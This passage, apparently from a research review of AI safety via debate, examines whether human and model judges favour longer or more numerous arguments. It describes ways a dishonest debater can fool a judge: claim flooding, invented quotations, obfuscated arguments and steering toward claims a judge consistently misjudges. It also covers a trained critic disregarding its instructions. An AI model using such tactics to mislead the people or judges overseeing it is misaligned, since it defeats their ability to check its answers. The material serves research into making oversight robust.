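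A judge can be misled even by plenty of genuine evidence. Human consultants quoted about 400 new characters of the story per round, compared with about 360 for two human debaters combined, yet consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Every quotation was real, but there was no opponent to supply the ones the consultant left out.

Michael and colleagues published an example in which a debater quoted a long passage and still lost. The debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A correctly argued that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan, while debater B argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave B a 70% chance of being right and asked for the whole passage about the sale. B eventually used a turn to copy out as much of it as the limit allowed.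 By then A had quoted later passages in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge chose A with 99% confidence, because A's evidence came later in the story and B hadn't disputed it.

On the same question, a judge who heard only a consultant arguing for B's answer got it wrong. The researchers picked this example because it shows debate working well, so it is weak evidence of how often judges discount a long quotation, but it does show how a judge can do so once the opponent has supplied the context.

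### Do longer debates make people less accurate?

Khan and colleagues ran the only experiment in these studies that varied argument length for human judges. In November 2023, before settling on word limits, they collected 578 verdicts on 32 questions under two conditions. Each argument had to be 80 to 110 words long in the short condition and 300 to 350 words in the long one. A three-round debate was therefore roughly 500 to 650 words in the short condition and about 2,000 in the long one.

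The paper charts the results but doesn't discuss the difference between the two conditions. Across its experiments with GPT-4 debaters, people who read a finished debate were right between 86% and 92% of the time. Tripling the length therefore doesn't seem to have changed accuracy dramatically, although it could have made a difference of a few points. These results give no sign that 2,000 words of debate overwhelm a trained human judge.

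The result is also compatible with a strong preference for length, since the limits in each condition seem to have applied to both debaters. The researchers would have had to pair a debater from the short condition with one from the long condition to detect that preference.

In the survey, conducted shortly before this experiment, nine of the 16 annotators said longer arguments were easier to judge, six saw no difference, and seven would have found more than three rounds useful. These annotators were trained and carefully selected, and people who judge a single debate online may have less patience. Finding an argument easier to judge also doesn't necessarily mean judging it better. A longer argument may feel easier because it answers more of the judge's doubts, or because it looks complete when it isn't.

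Khan and colleagues concluded that people and model judges probably differ in what persuades them. With models as judges, a version of Claude 2.1 had a rating of 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60, which means the first should beat the second in 69% of debates. When people judged debates between copies of each model, the results for the two were very similar. This evidence is indirect, since the two models never faced each other in front of a human judge, but it is a reason not to assume that people respond to length as GPT-4-Turbo did in the word-count tournament.

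### How much do people favour longer chatbot answers?

Far more data exists on people comparing chatbot answers than on people judging debates. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers helped write the questions, which covered health, finance and local culture. Three annotators compared each pair of answers on a smartphone, without knowing which models had written them, and could call a tie. A version of GPT-4 judged the same pairs, more than 21,000 in all.

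When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 preferred it about 60% of the time. People preferred the longer answer slightly more often than GPT-4 did. Both preferences generally grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. Watts and colleagues suggest that very long answers may have contained gibberish, because many models wrote poorly in these languages. If so, both people and GPT-4 took content into account as well as length.

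The researchers didn't pad any answers, so the study can't show how much of this preference was for length itself. They noticed that people liked answers with everyday language, good formatting and examples, and examples make an answer longer.

The comparison between people and GPT-4 is even less reliable, because GPT-4 declared fewer ties. When both answers contained invented information, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so only 53% of the time. If GPT-4 chose more or less at random in those cases, its measured preference for the longer answer would move towards 50%, making it look less biased than the human annotators.

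Other comparisons differ on whether people or models favour length more. Dubois and colleagues' results suggest that a GPT-4 judge favoured long answers more than Chatbot Arena's voters did, while the raters in Hu and colleagues' study preferred detailed answers about as often as the model judge did. The difference between people and models probably depends on the questions, the language and the particular judge, and it is small in at least two of these three studies.

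Adjusting people's votes for length wouldn't settle how biased the voters are, because the adjustment doesn't separate a preference for extra words from a preference for the information in them.

### What can these ratings tell us about debate?

Someone comparing two chatbot answers is much like a debate judge who has read only the opening statements. Both have two independently written texts, and nobody has pointed out what is wrong with either. Ratings of chatbot answers are therefore most relevant to judges who decide early, as judges did in a quarter of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues examined. By contrast, none of the annotators who answered the survey in the study by Khan and colleagues said they usually decided after the first round.

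An opponent's reply should weaken any preference for padding, but none of the studies with human judges measured by how much.

People also use different standards for rating answers than for judging debates. A rater usually looks for the more helpful answer, and extra detail can be helpful even if it has no bearing on which answer is correct. A debate judge has to decide which answer is true, and should ignore detail that doesn't help with that. Ratings may therefore overstate how much length would sway a judge.

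They could also understate it. Raters can often check an answer against what they already know, whereas the judges in the story debates had to rely on what the debaters chose to show them. A judge with less information may depend more on how thorough a case looks. Because these differences would have opposite effects, a 60% preference for longer answers can't be converted into an expected win rate for a wordier debater.

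A direct test could pit 100-word turns against 300-word turns, as in the word-count tournament, but with people as judges and a padded version of the short turns for comparison. If each person judged only one debate, about 200 verdicts would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% for the wordier debater. Khan and colleagues collected nearly three times as many in their length experiment.

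## Does the number of claims matter apart from their length?

No published debate experiment appears to have varied the number of claims while keeping their quality and the turn length the same. The closest evidence comes from models that judged legal cases after reading one argument for each side. A few of these models favoured the side that made more points, even fewer favoured the side that made fewer points, and most had no clear preference. Experiments on people suggest that the effect depends on how carefully the reader thinks.

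### How could a test separate claims from words?

Word count is a poor guide to the number of claims. A 120-word turn can contain two 60-word claims or six 20-word claims, and padding a turn lengthens it without adding claims.

To separate the effect of the number of claims from that of length, researchers could write a set of 20-word claims in advance and have someone who knows the source rate each one by itself. They could then match a turn containing six of these claims against a turn containing two equally good ones and 80 words of neutral text, such as a restatement of the question, so that both turns have 120 words. To check whether the judge dislikes filler, they could also match the two claims with the neutral text against the same two without it.

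If all six claims are sound, though, the judge should prefer them. Suppose the two answers start equally likely, and each claim independently doubles the odds in favour of the debater's answer. Two claims raise the odds to 4 to 1, and six raise them to 64 to 1. A judge who followed the evidence perfectly would therefore respond strongly to the number of claims. To find a bias, the researchers would also need a version in which the extra claims are false or irrelevant to the question. If those claims won debates too, the judge would be responding to the number itself.

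The effect might be small. If the side with more claims truly wins 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent debates for an 80% chance of detecting it. Judging that many debates is feasible with model judges but much harder with human judges.

### How do people respond to extra arguments?

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) varied both the number and the quality of arguments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. In one experiment, students read three or nine arguments for a new comprehensive exam, either all strong or all weak. Some students believed the exam would affect them, while others believed it would come too late to do so.

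Students with nothing at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students who expected to take the exam, nine arguments were more persuasive than three if they were strong, but less persuasive if they were weak.

Petty and Cacioppo propose that people who don't care much about an issue use the number of arguments as a shortcut, while people who do care think about what each argument says. If debate judges behave the same way, claim flooding should work on inattentive judges and backfire with attentive ones. However, nine arguments normally take more words than three, so the students with nothing at stake may have been responding partly to length.

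Their other experiment included a mixed message of three strong arguments and three weak ones. The mixed message was more persuasive than the three strong arguments alone for students with little at stake, but not for students with more at stake.

Weak points can also make a strong case look weaker. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (2017), Sivanathan and Kakkar found that people judged a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when a list of serious ones also included minor ones. People seem to have averaged the side effects instead of adding them up. If a serious side effect counts for 8 and a minor one for 2, the total is 10 but the average is 5. If a debate judge averages claims like this, a debater would do better to make one strong claim than to add weaker ones to it.

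Reading a list of side effects differs a lot from judging a debate, and none of these readers heard an opponent. A debate judge may also forget a weak claim that nobody mentions again, or remember it because the opponent has just refuted it.

### Are chatbots more persuasive when they state more facts?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and used language models to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of them.

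The models generally changed people's attitudes more when they made more of these claims per conversation. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence was also one of the most effective ways to make it persuasive. But the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

We would expect this pattern if claim flooding worked, since the amount of information apparently persuaded people even as more of it was wrong. However, no opposing debater pointed out the false claims, and people chatting about politics had little reason to check them. A model that states more facts may also write more or sound more confident, so we can't tell whether the number of claims itself changed people's attitudes.

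### Do many arguments persuade a model when nobody replies?

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had one model try to convince another of a false statement. They gave the persuader eleven strategies drawn from psychology, including offering many arguments, offering good arguments, claiming authority and repeating the point. The listener then answered a question about the statement, and the persuader succeeded if the listener gave the false answer.

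Two published examples, with GPT-4o as both persuader and listener, show how uneven the results can be. In one, the persuader claimed that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, when he had worked in Munich. A long series of arguments failed to convince the listener, but a message from a supposed scholar, citing an institute and a journal, succeeded. In the other, the persuader claimed that the Royal Society of British Artists had declared Thai its official language. The series of arguments convinced the listener, but the supposed scholar's message did not.

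Hardly any of the arguments in either series were evidence for the claim. The persuader said that Paris is famous for its fashion and architecture, which has no bearing on where Roth worked. It also said that adopting Thai might attract new members and corporate sponsors, which would at best be a reason to adopt it. GPT-4o accepted the second claim anyway, so many irrelevant points can evidently sometimes persuade a model.

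Ju and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on the subject. When they sorted the false facts into four subject areas, no single strategy was best in all four for most of the models they tested. They also suggest that GPT-4o defended facts about real people more firmly than general knowledge. But an instruction to give many arguments changes the length and content of a message as well as the number of points, and two examples can't show how much the number matters on average.

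Another reason not to apply these results to debate is that a model can be easy to persuade with one argument but hard to persuade with two opposing ones, as the legal study found. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, changed its verdict in 82% of cases after reading a one-sided argument against that verdict. When it read an argument from each side, it was among the models least affected by which advocate was better. This did not reflect good judgment, since swapping the order of the two sides reversed 58% of its verdicts.

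### Do model judges favour the side with more arguments?

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, came closer to a debate by giving model judges an argument from each side. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one of the court's judges had dissented in each case, so there was no agreed right answer.

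Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt limited each argument to 300 words. The advocates never saw what the other side had written, so their arguments were like opening statements. The researchers then asked 20 judges to read the same pairs of arguments and decide who should win. They counted the same model with more or less reasoning as two judges.

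For 12 of the 20 judges, the side with more arguments won between 48% and 54% of the time, which is too close to even to show a preference. The table shows the other eight, along with how often each judge changed its verdict in a separate test where it read only an argument by GPT-5.1 against its first choice.

| Judge | Wins for the side with more arguments | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
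|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 57% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 57% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 55% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 54% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 46% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 45% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, less reasoning | 43% | 11% |

The five judges that favoured more arguments were all easy to sway with a one-sided case, and the three that favoured fewer were all hard to sway. (Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the one-sided test.) This somewhat resembles Petty and Cacioppo's result, with the more easily persuaded readers relying on the number of arguments. But several other judges don't fit this pattern. Mistral Small, for example, changed its verdict in 75% of the one-sided tests, yet the side with more arguments won only 49% of its cases.

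Suttle and Lillis also fitted a logistic regression, which uses the number of arguments instead of just which side had more. They found a significant relationship for 12 judges. Ten, including both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured more arguments, and the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro favoured fewer. GPT-5.1's apparent preference for fewer arguments disappeared.

The relationships between argument count and winning were mostly modest. For the Qwen judges, each additional argument multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.4, which would raise an even chance to 58%. For Claude Sonnet, each additional argument would raise an even chance to about 54%.

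### Is it really the number of arguments?

Suttle and Lillis concluded that the number of arguments has a small but significant effect on most of the judges. But they didn't tell the advocates how many arguments to make, so it's not clear that the relationship is causal.

The results for individual advocates suggest that the number of arguments was not what mattered most. Claude averaged 4.3 arguments per text, GPT-5.1 3.8, GPT-4o 3.7 and Gemini 3.5. Judges typically found Claude and Gemini about equally persuasive, even though their averages were the furthest apart. The most lopsided match was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, whose averages were almost the same.

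An apparent preference for more or fewer arguments could also be a preference for a particular advocate. Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest arguments as an advocate and favoured the side with fewer as a judge, while Claude made the most and leaned towards the side with more. The same pattern would appear if models preferred their own writing. The regression can't rule this out because it used only the number of arguments to predict who won.

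The strength of the case could also explain the result. An advocate with a good case has more points to make, and a judge who sides with that advocate may be responding to the points themselves rather than to their number. The 300-word limit helps separate the number of arguments from length, but the analysis doesn't adjust for how many words each advocate wrote.

Arguments were also difficult to count. Suttle and Lillis defined an argument as a freestanding point that directly supports the advocate's overall position. Two research assistants applied this definition to 50 texts and agreed on the count for only one. One assistant consistently counted fewer arguments, combining points that the other counted separately.

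Suttle chose between the two counts for each text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then counted the arguments in all 1,200 texts. Its counts had a correlation of 0.55 with the chosen counts, so they explained only about 30% of the variation. Random counting errors would usually make a real effect look smaller than it is. But Claude was also counting its own arguments, and if it tended to split those more finely than other advocates' arguments, the comparison between advocates would also be biased.

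The content of the main argument seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of arguments. Across all the judges, advocates who relied mainly on a law's purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning than those who relied mainly on its wording. GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, relied mainly on the wording in 35% of its texts, compared with 14% to 27% for the others. Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when they have no better argument, so the lower odds don't prove that arguing from purpose loses cases.

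Using several types of argument instead of one made little difference. It helped significantly with only three of the 20 judges, and with those three, the advocates won at most about 4% more often than expected.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of texts, each pair arguing for the same side. Claude, which made the most arguments, won 57% of its comparisons according to one graduate and 44% according to the other, and neither figure is clearly different from 50%. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest. They agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so this is weak evidence about what lawyers find persuasive, but there is no sign that they consistently favoured the advocate with the most arguments.

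### Did stronger debaters use more quotations?

Quotations are easier to count than arguments, but their number doesn't show how many claims a debater made, because a single claim can have several quotations or none. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran under their usual word limits, the stronger versions of each model used more verified quotations.

That was true of debaters with best-of-N selection and of those with a critic. Best-of-N selection only chooses among drafts, so the rating model evidently gave higher scores to drafts with more verified quotations or with some other quality that went along with them.

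Across models, however, the Claude models used the most quotations, but theirs were shorter, and GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger debater. Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations matched the story, which Khan and colleagues think is probably one reason for its success. Weaker debaters invented more quotations and repeated themselves more often. So having more quotations didn't make up for their being shorter or less reliable.

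Khan and colleagues instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations, but found that model judges sometimes believed unverified ones. This could help a debater who invents many quotations. Such debaters were generally among the weaker ones in the tournament, so any advantage they got from inventing quotations wasn't enough to make them strong.

A judge who counted quotations would also do badly on some questions. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, the reader had to infer the answer or guess beyond what the story said. In those debates, the debater with the correct answer may have had little to quote, while the opponent could have found several passages that looked relevant.

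These counts can't show what would happen if a debater simply added quotations. Stronger debaters may have chosen more relevant passages and explained them better, so a weak debater who only quoted more often might gain nothing. Khan and colleagues could test this with their existing transcripts by adding a genuine but irrelevant quotation to one side, removing the same number of words elsewhere, and asking the judge again.

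### Would a limit on claims work better than a limit on words?

In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the prompts came close to limiting how many claims Bob, the critic, could make. Both main prompts told Bob to find the "single, outcome-changing error" in Alice's solution. When the researchers instead prompted Bob to mislead the judge, they still asked for only his single most convincing argument.

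Comparing these prompts can't show whether the instruction to make one point helped, because all of them included it. The researchers varied the word limit but report no run in which Bob could list any number of errors. They penalised him for extra words but not for extra objections. Bob followed the instruction in at least one published debate, where he repeated the phrase from his prompt and then explained one mistake. But training made him ignore the instruction to confirm correct solutions, so he might have ignored this one too whenever a second objection won more votes.

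Unlike a word limit, a limit on the number of claims would leave Bob room to explain a subtle error. If long critiques win mainly because they contain more accusations than the judge can check, Bob could safely have 400 words as long as he used them all on one error. But if they win because the judge likes long or emphatic text, limiting the number of claims wouldn't help.

The researchers could test this by training Bob under four conditions, combining a short or long word limit with either one objection or an unlimited number. The hard part would be enforcing the limit on objections, because another model would have to count them and Bob could learn to pack three into one long sentence. The two research assistants in the legal study rarely agreed, so the counting model would need a much stricter definition of a single objection than they had.

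Limiting the length of each point is easier to enforce, but it doesn't limit the number of points. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar when training Alice without Bob, asking her to write her solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time. Her accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the format, then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics. The result shows that dividing a case into short, separate points doesn't necessarily make the judge harder to fool, though it doesn't show how a limit on Bob's objections would work.

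## Does favouring length help the debater who is wrong?

A judge who favours length helps whichever debater writes more, so the preference mainly reduces accuracy when the debater with the wrong answer writes more. No published experiment appears to have measured whether wrong debaters write more when they are free to. The closest experiment lengthened one side of a debate judged by humans. The longer side probably gained, but the result isn't statistically significant on its own. There is somewhat better evidence that wrong debaters gain from writing free prose, whatever its length.

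### An invented judge

Suppose a judge's chance of picking the correct answer is

$$P = \sigma\left(1.1 + 0.8\,\ln\frac{w_C}{w_I}\right)$$

Here w<sub>C</sub> is the number of words the correct side writes, w<sub>I</sub> is the number the incorrect side writes, and σ is the logistic function. The numbers 1.1 and 0.8 are invented and don't describe any real judge.

| Who writes more | Judge accuracy |
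|---|---|
| Neither side | 75% |
| The wrong side, by three times | 56% |
| The correct side, by three times | 88% |
| Either side by three times, equally often | 72% |

The judge's preference for length is equally strong in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 56% to 88%. If the wrong side wrote about four times as much as the right side, the judge would be right only half the time.

When each side is longer equally often, this judge loses only three points on average from the preference, because it loses 19 points when the wrong side is longer and gains 13 when the correct side is. The correct side would have to be longer in about 60% of these lopsided debates for the gains to offset the losses.

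The Elo gain from longer turns doesn't show whether accuracy suffers, because that also depends on which side writes more. The correct side often has more to quote, but a debater who makes things up can always add more. If the debaters have different roles, one role may nearly always write more. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit won almost every problem, and most of the solutions it beat were correct.

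A loose word limit only partly solves the problem. Khan and colleagues accepted turns of 70 to 150 words, so one debater could write about twice as much as the other. The invented judge's accuracy would fall to 62% if the wrong side always wrote 150 words and the correct side always wrote 70.

### How much does a reply cost?

The table shows how many claims would go unanswered under equal word limits if a claim takes 15 words and a rebuttal takes 50.

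| Words per turn | Claims that fit | Rebuttals that fit | Claims left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 150 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 300 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 600 | 40 | 12 | 28 |

An equal word limit restricts how many claims a debater can make, but the opponent still can't answer them all. Answering all ten claims in a 150-word turn would take 500 words, so an opponent with the same limit can answer only about a third of them, and then has no room for its own case. A tighter limit leaves fewer unanswered claims for the judge to assess, but the opponent can still answer only about a third. An organiser could allow extra words for replies, but a debater who wanted to flood the judge could use them to make more claims.

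A debater with the correct answer can also flood the judge with claims, and true claims should be at least as much work to rebut as false ones. If both sides did this, the judge would have twenty claims and hardly any replies, which is much like reading two separate consultants. This probably helps the wrong side more, because its claims don't have to be true and the opponent who might have exposed them rarely replies.

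Correct debaters do seem to lose some debates because they reply inadequately. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the correct debater hadn't responded adequately to its opponent's arguments. Those judges got 12% of debates wrong, so wrong verdicts with an inadequate reply made up about 3% of all debates. The category includes any poor response, so we can't tell how often the debater ran out of room.

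### Can the honest debater refute one claim and dismiss the rest?

The honest debater may not have to answer all ten claims. It can use 50 words to show that one is false and the remaining 100 for its own case, then ask the judge to discount the other nine claims. Under the rule in the original debate proposal, one exposed flaw decides the debate, so the judge would discount them automatically. Michael and colleagues point out that if lies are easier to refute than the truth, the best strategy under that rule is never to lie.

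For this to work, the judge has to recognise that the rebuttal is right, trust the unanswered claims less because of it, and not treat the honest debater's silence about them as agreement. The judge also has to check accusations of lying, since a dishonest debater can also make them with little effort.

Model judges often fail to recognise a good rebuttal. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve were about logic problems, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that rebuttal. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. In six of them, the wrong debater exploited an ambiguous question. In two, it got the judge to focus on only part of the question.

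It's also unclear how much one false claim should count against a debater. Suppose opponents catch debaters defending the wrong answer in a false claim in 60% of debates, and those defending the right answer in 30%. Catching a false claim then raises the odds that the debater is wrong from even to 2:1, which is useful but not conclusive. If both sides made false claims equally often, catching one wouldn't help the judge identify the right answer. This could plausibly happen in experiments that assign the answers and reward both debaters for persuasion. An automatic loss for lying therefore makes more sense as an incentive during training than as a way to reach the right verdict in a particular debate.

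Some debate rules make flooding more effective. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a study of overconfidence in debaters, used instructions that required debaters to address every major opposing argument and counted any they dropped as conceded. A debater who answered three of ten claims would concede the other seven, unless the judge considered them minor. The study didn't compare this rule with an alternative, so we don't know how many verdicts it would change.

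Telling the judge to be strict may not be enough. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice, the solver, without a critic, they told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it. A single unsupported claim could therefore lose Alice the game, but Alice's fake endorsements still persuaded the judge.

The strategy fails if the honest debater can't find a false claim to refute. Michael and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument with many steps. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but neither can say with confidence which step contains the mistake. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a protocol to deal with this in recursive debate, where the debaters break a complex problem into simpler subproblems.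 The work is theoretical, and the experiments with free-text debates don't use the protocol.

### Does free prose help the wrong side?

The clearest evidence that the content of extra words matters comes from a test by Khan and colleagues. Their judge was most accurate when debaters could use only quotations, least accurate when they could use only their own prose, and in between when they could use both. GPT-4-Turbo both wrote and judged the texts, and the order was the same in debate and consultancy. Since one side must win each debate, lower accuracy means that the wrong side won more often.

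Khan and colleagues explain that a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily in its own words than when it can only quote, because it then has to find real passages that look favourable. They still kept the version with both quotations and arguments, because it is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

The test varied the kind of text rather than the amount, so it doesn't measure the effect of length. But it suggests that extra quotations would tend to help the correct side and extra prose the wrong one. A single word limit on both restricts useful evidence along with lies. Researchers could instead try a tighter limit on prose than on quotations.

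This probably wouldn't work as well outside reading comprehension. The researchers chose questions that people with access to the story could reliably answer, so the text usually contained support for the correct answer. A debate about a mathematical proof or a forecast may have no such text to quote.

### What happened when researchers lengthened one side?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, lengthened the correct side's case in some debates and the wrong side's in others. The debates were about four detective stories, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles: long-winded, full of jargon, built on logical fallacies, or designed to anchor the judge on an early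 piece of information.

The analysis covers 369 verdicts from people recruited online, who each judged one debate. About 80 people were assigned a debate with a long-winded side. The judges hadn't read the story, had to spend a minimum time on each turn, and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

Across all four styles, verdicts shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The long-winded style had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but its interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. Its p-value was 0.21 after correction for testing four styles, so this isn't firm evidence that length alone had an effect. The four estimates were too similar to show that length mattered more than jargon or fallacies.

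The longer text also included an additional reason to suspect its target, so the experiment changed both length and the number of claims. Liu and colleagues left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal had been written in reply to the shorter version and couldn't address the extra reason. The 11-point shift might therefore reflect an unanswered argument as much as a preference for length.

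The way the debates were selected may have made the effect larger. Each rewritten debate was tried on six model judges and kept only if at least one judge moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away; otherwise it was generated again. A debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, but an ordinary wordy debater wouldn't.

The main analysis averages the shift over correct and wrong sides, so it can't show which side gained more from the extra text. The judges chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than chance. For such judges, a preference for length should help the correct side about as much as it hurts that side, as long as each side is the longer one equally often. The experiment met this condition, but real debates might not.

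Judges who could tell which side was biased chose that side less often than judges who could not (48% compared with 63%). Perhaps noticing a rhetorical trick helps people resist it. But judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. This fits the result for quotations, although the stories may differ in how much physical evidence points to the culprit.

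### Do wrong debaters win without writing more?

A debater who is wrong can mislead a model judge even when both sides have the same word limit, as they did in Carro and colleagues' debates. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% before the debates to 48% after them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%.

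Equal word limits didn't prevent Gemma's result, which looks like persuasion by the wrong side. But 48% is also about what we would expect from a judge that became confused and guessed. Judges that start out mostly right also have more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Elasky and colleagues provide better evidence about which way judges err. In their experiments on code and logic, approvals of wrong solutions made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats.

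For the weakest pair of models tested on code, extra speeches shifted the judge's errors in favour of proposers who were wrong. With only the critic's opening, the judge approved a wrong solution in 11.1% of cases and rejected a correct one in 11.4%. After two more speeches from each side, those figures were 14.9% and 7.5%. The total error rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.4%, so overall accuracy would not reveal the shift. Each side had the same number of extra speeches, so a longer debate can apparently help the wrong side even if neither debater writes more than the other.

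### When does a consistent error become dangerous?

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that random judging errors should average out over training, so the concern is systematic errors. A preference for length is systematic because it pushes verdicts towards the longer side in every debate. The paper leaves open how small systematic errors must be for training to be safe.

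A judge's systematic errors don't have to favour the wrong side, though. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged debates more accurately when drafts were chosen to suit its preferences. If those preferences mainly helped wrong debaters, its accuracy should have fallen. Accuracy was also higher when GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts than when GPT-4-Base, which has different preferences, selected them. This is encouraging, but the word limits had already removed most of the differences in length, so the result is weak evidence about what an unrestricted debater could do.

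Theoretical work is less reassuring. Carro and colleagues report that *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge has to be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims an adversary could steer the debate towards, and not just on average.

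Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to any one of 100 claims. If the judge's errors are random each time, steering doesn't help, and the debater wins 1% of the time. If the judge always gets the same claims wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is among them, and a debater who knows the judge well can steer the dispute to it. A preference for length could create such consistent errors wherever a long false explanation sounds better than a short true one.

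Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries could reduce the risk, provided the jurors don't share the same biases. If each juror is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three jurors is right 78% of the time and a vote of seven 87%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time however many jurors there are.

Repeated verdicts from one model seem to share many of the same mistakes, which limits how many a majority vote can correct. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated GPT-4-Turbo verdicts, debate accuracy rose by four percentage points, which removed about a fifth of the errors. Combining six human verdicts on each question raised accuracy to as much as 98%, compared with 88% for individual judges. The human test had only 47 questions, but people's mistakes seem to have overlapped much less than the model's.

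Carro and colleagues found a similar problem with panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, some of which were told to start from a false belief. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 54% to 56%, which could be chance. Discussion among seven judges improved accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed models, but not when all seven were copies of Claude. The mixed panels also had different assigned personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

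A mixed panel of judges would protect against padding only if its members disagreed about length. In Soumik's padding test, the five judges disagreed under the plain prompt, but they all preferred longer answers under the prompt with scoring criteria, so a vote among them would have kept that preference.
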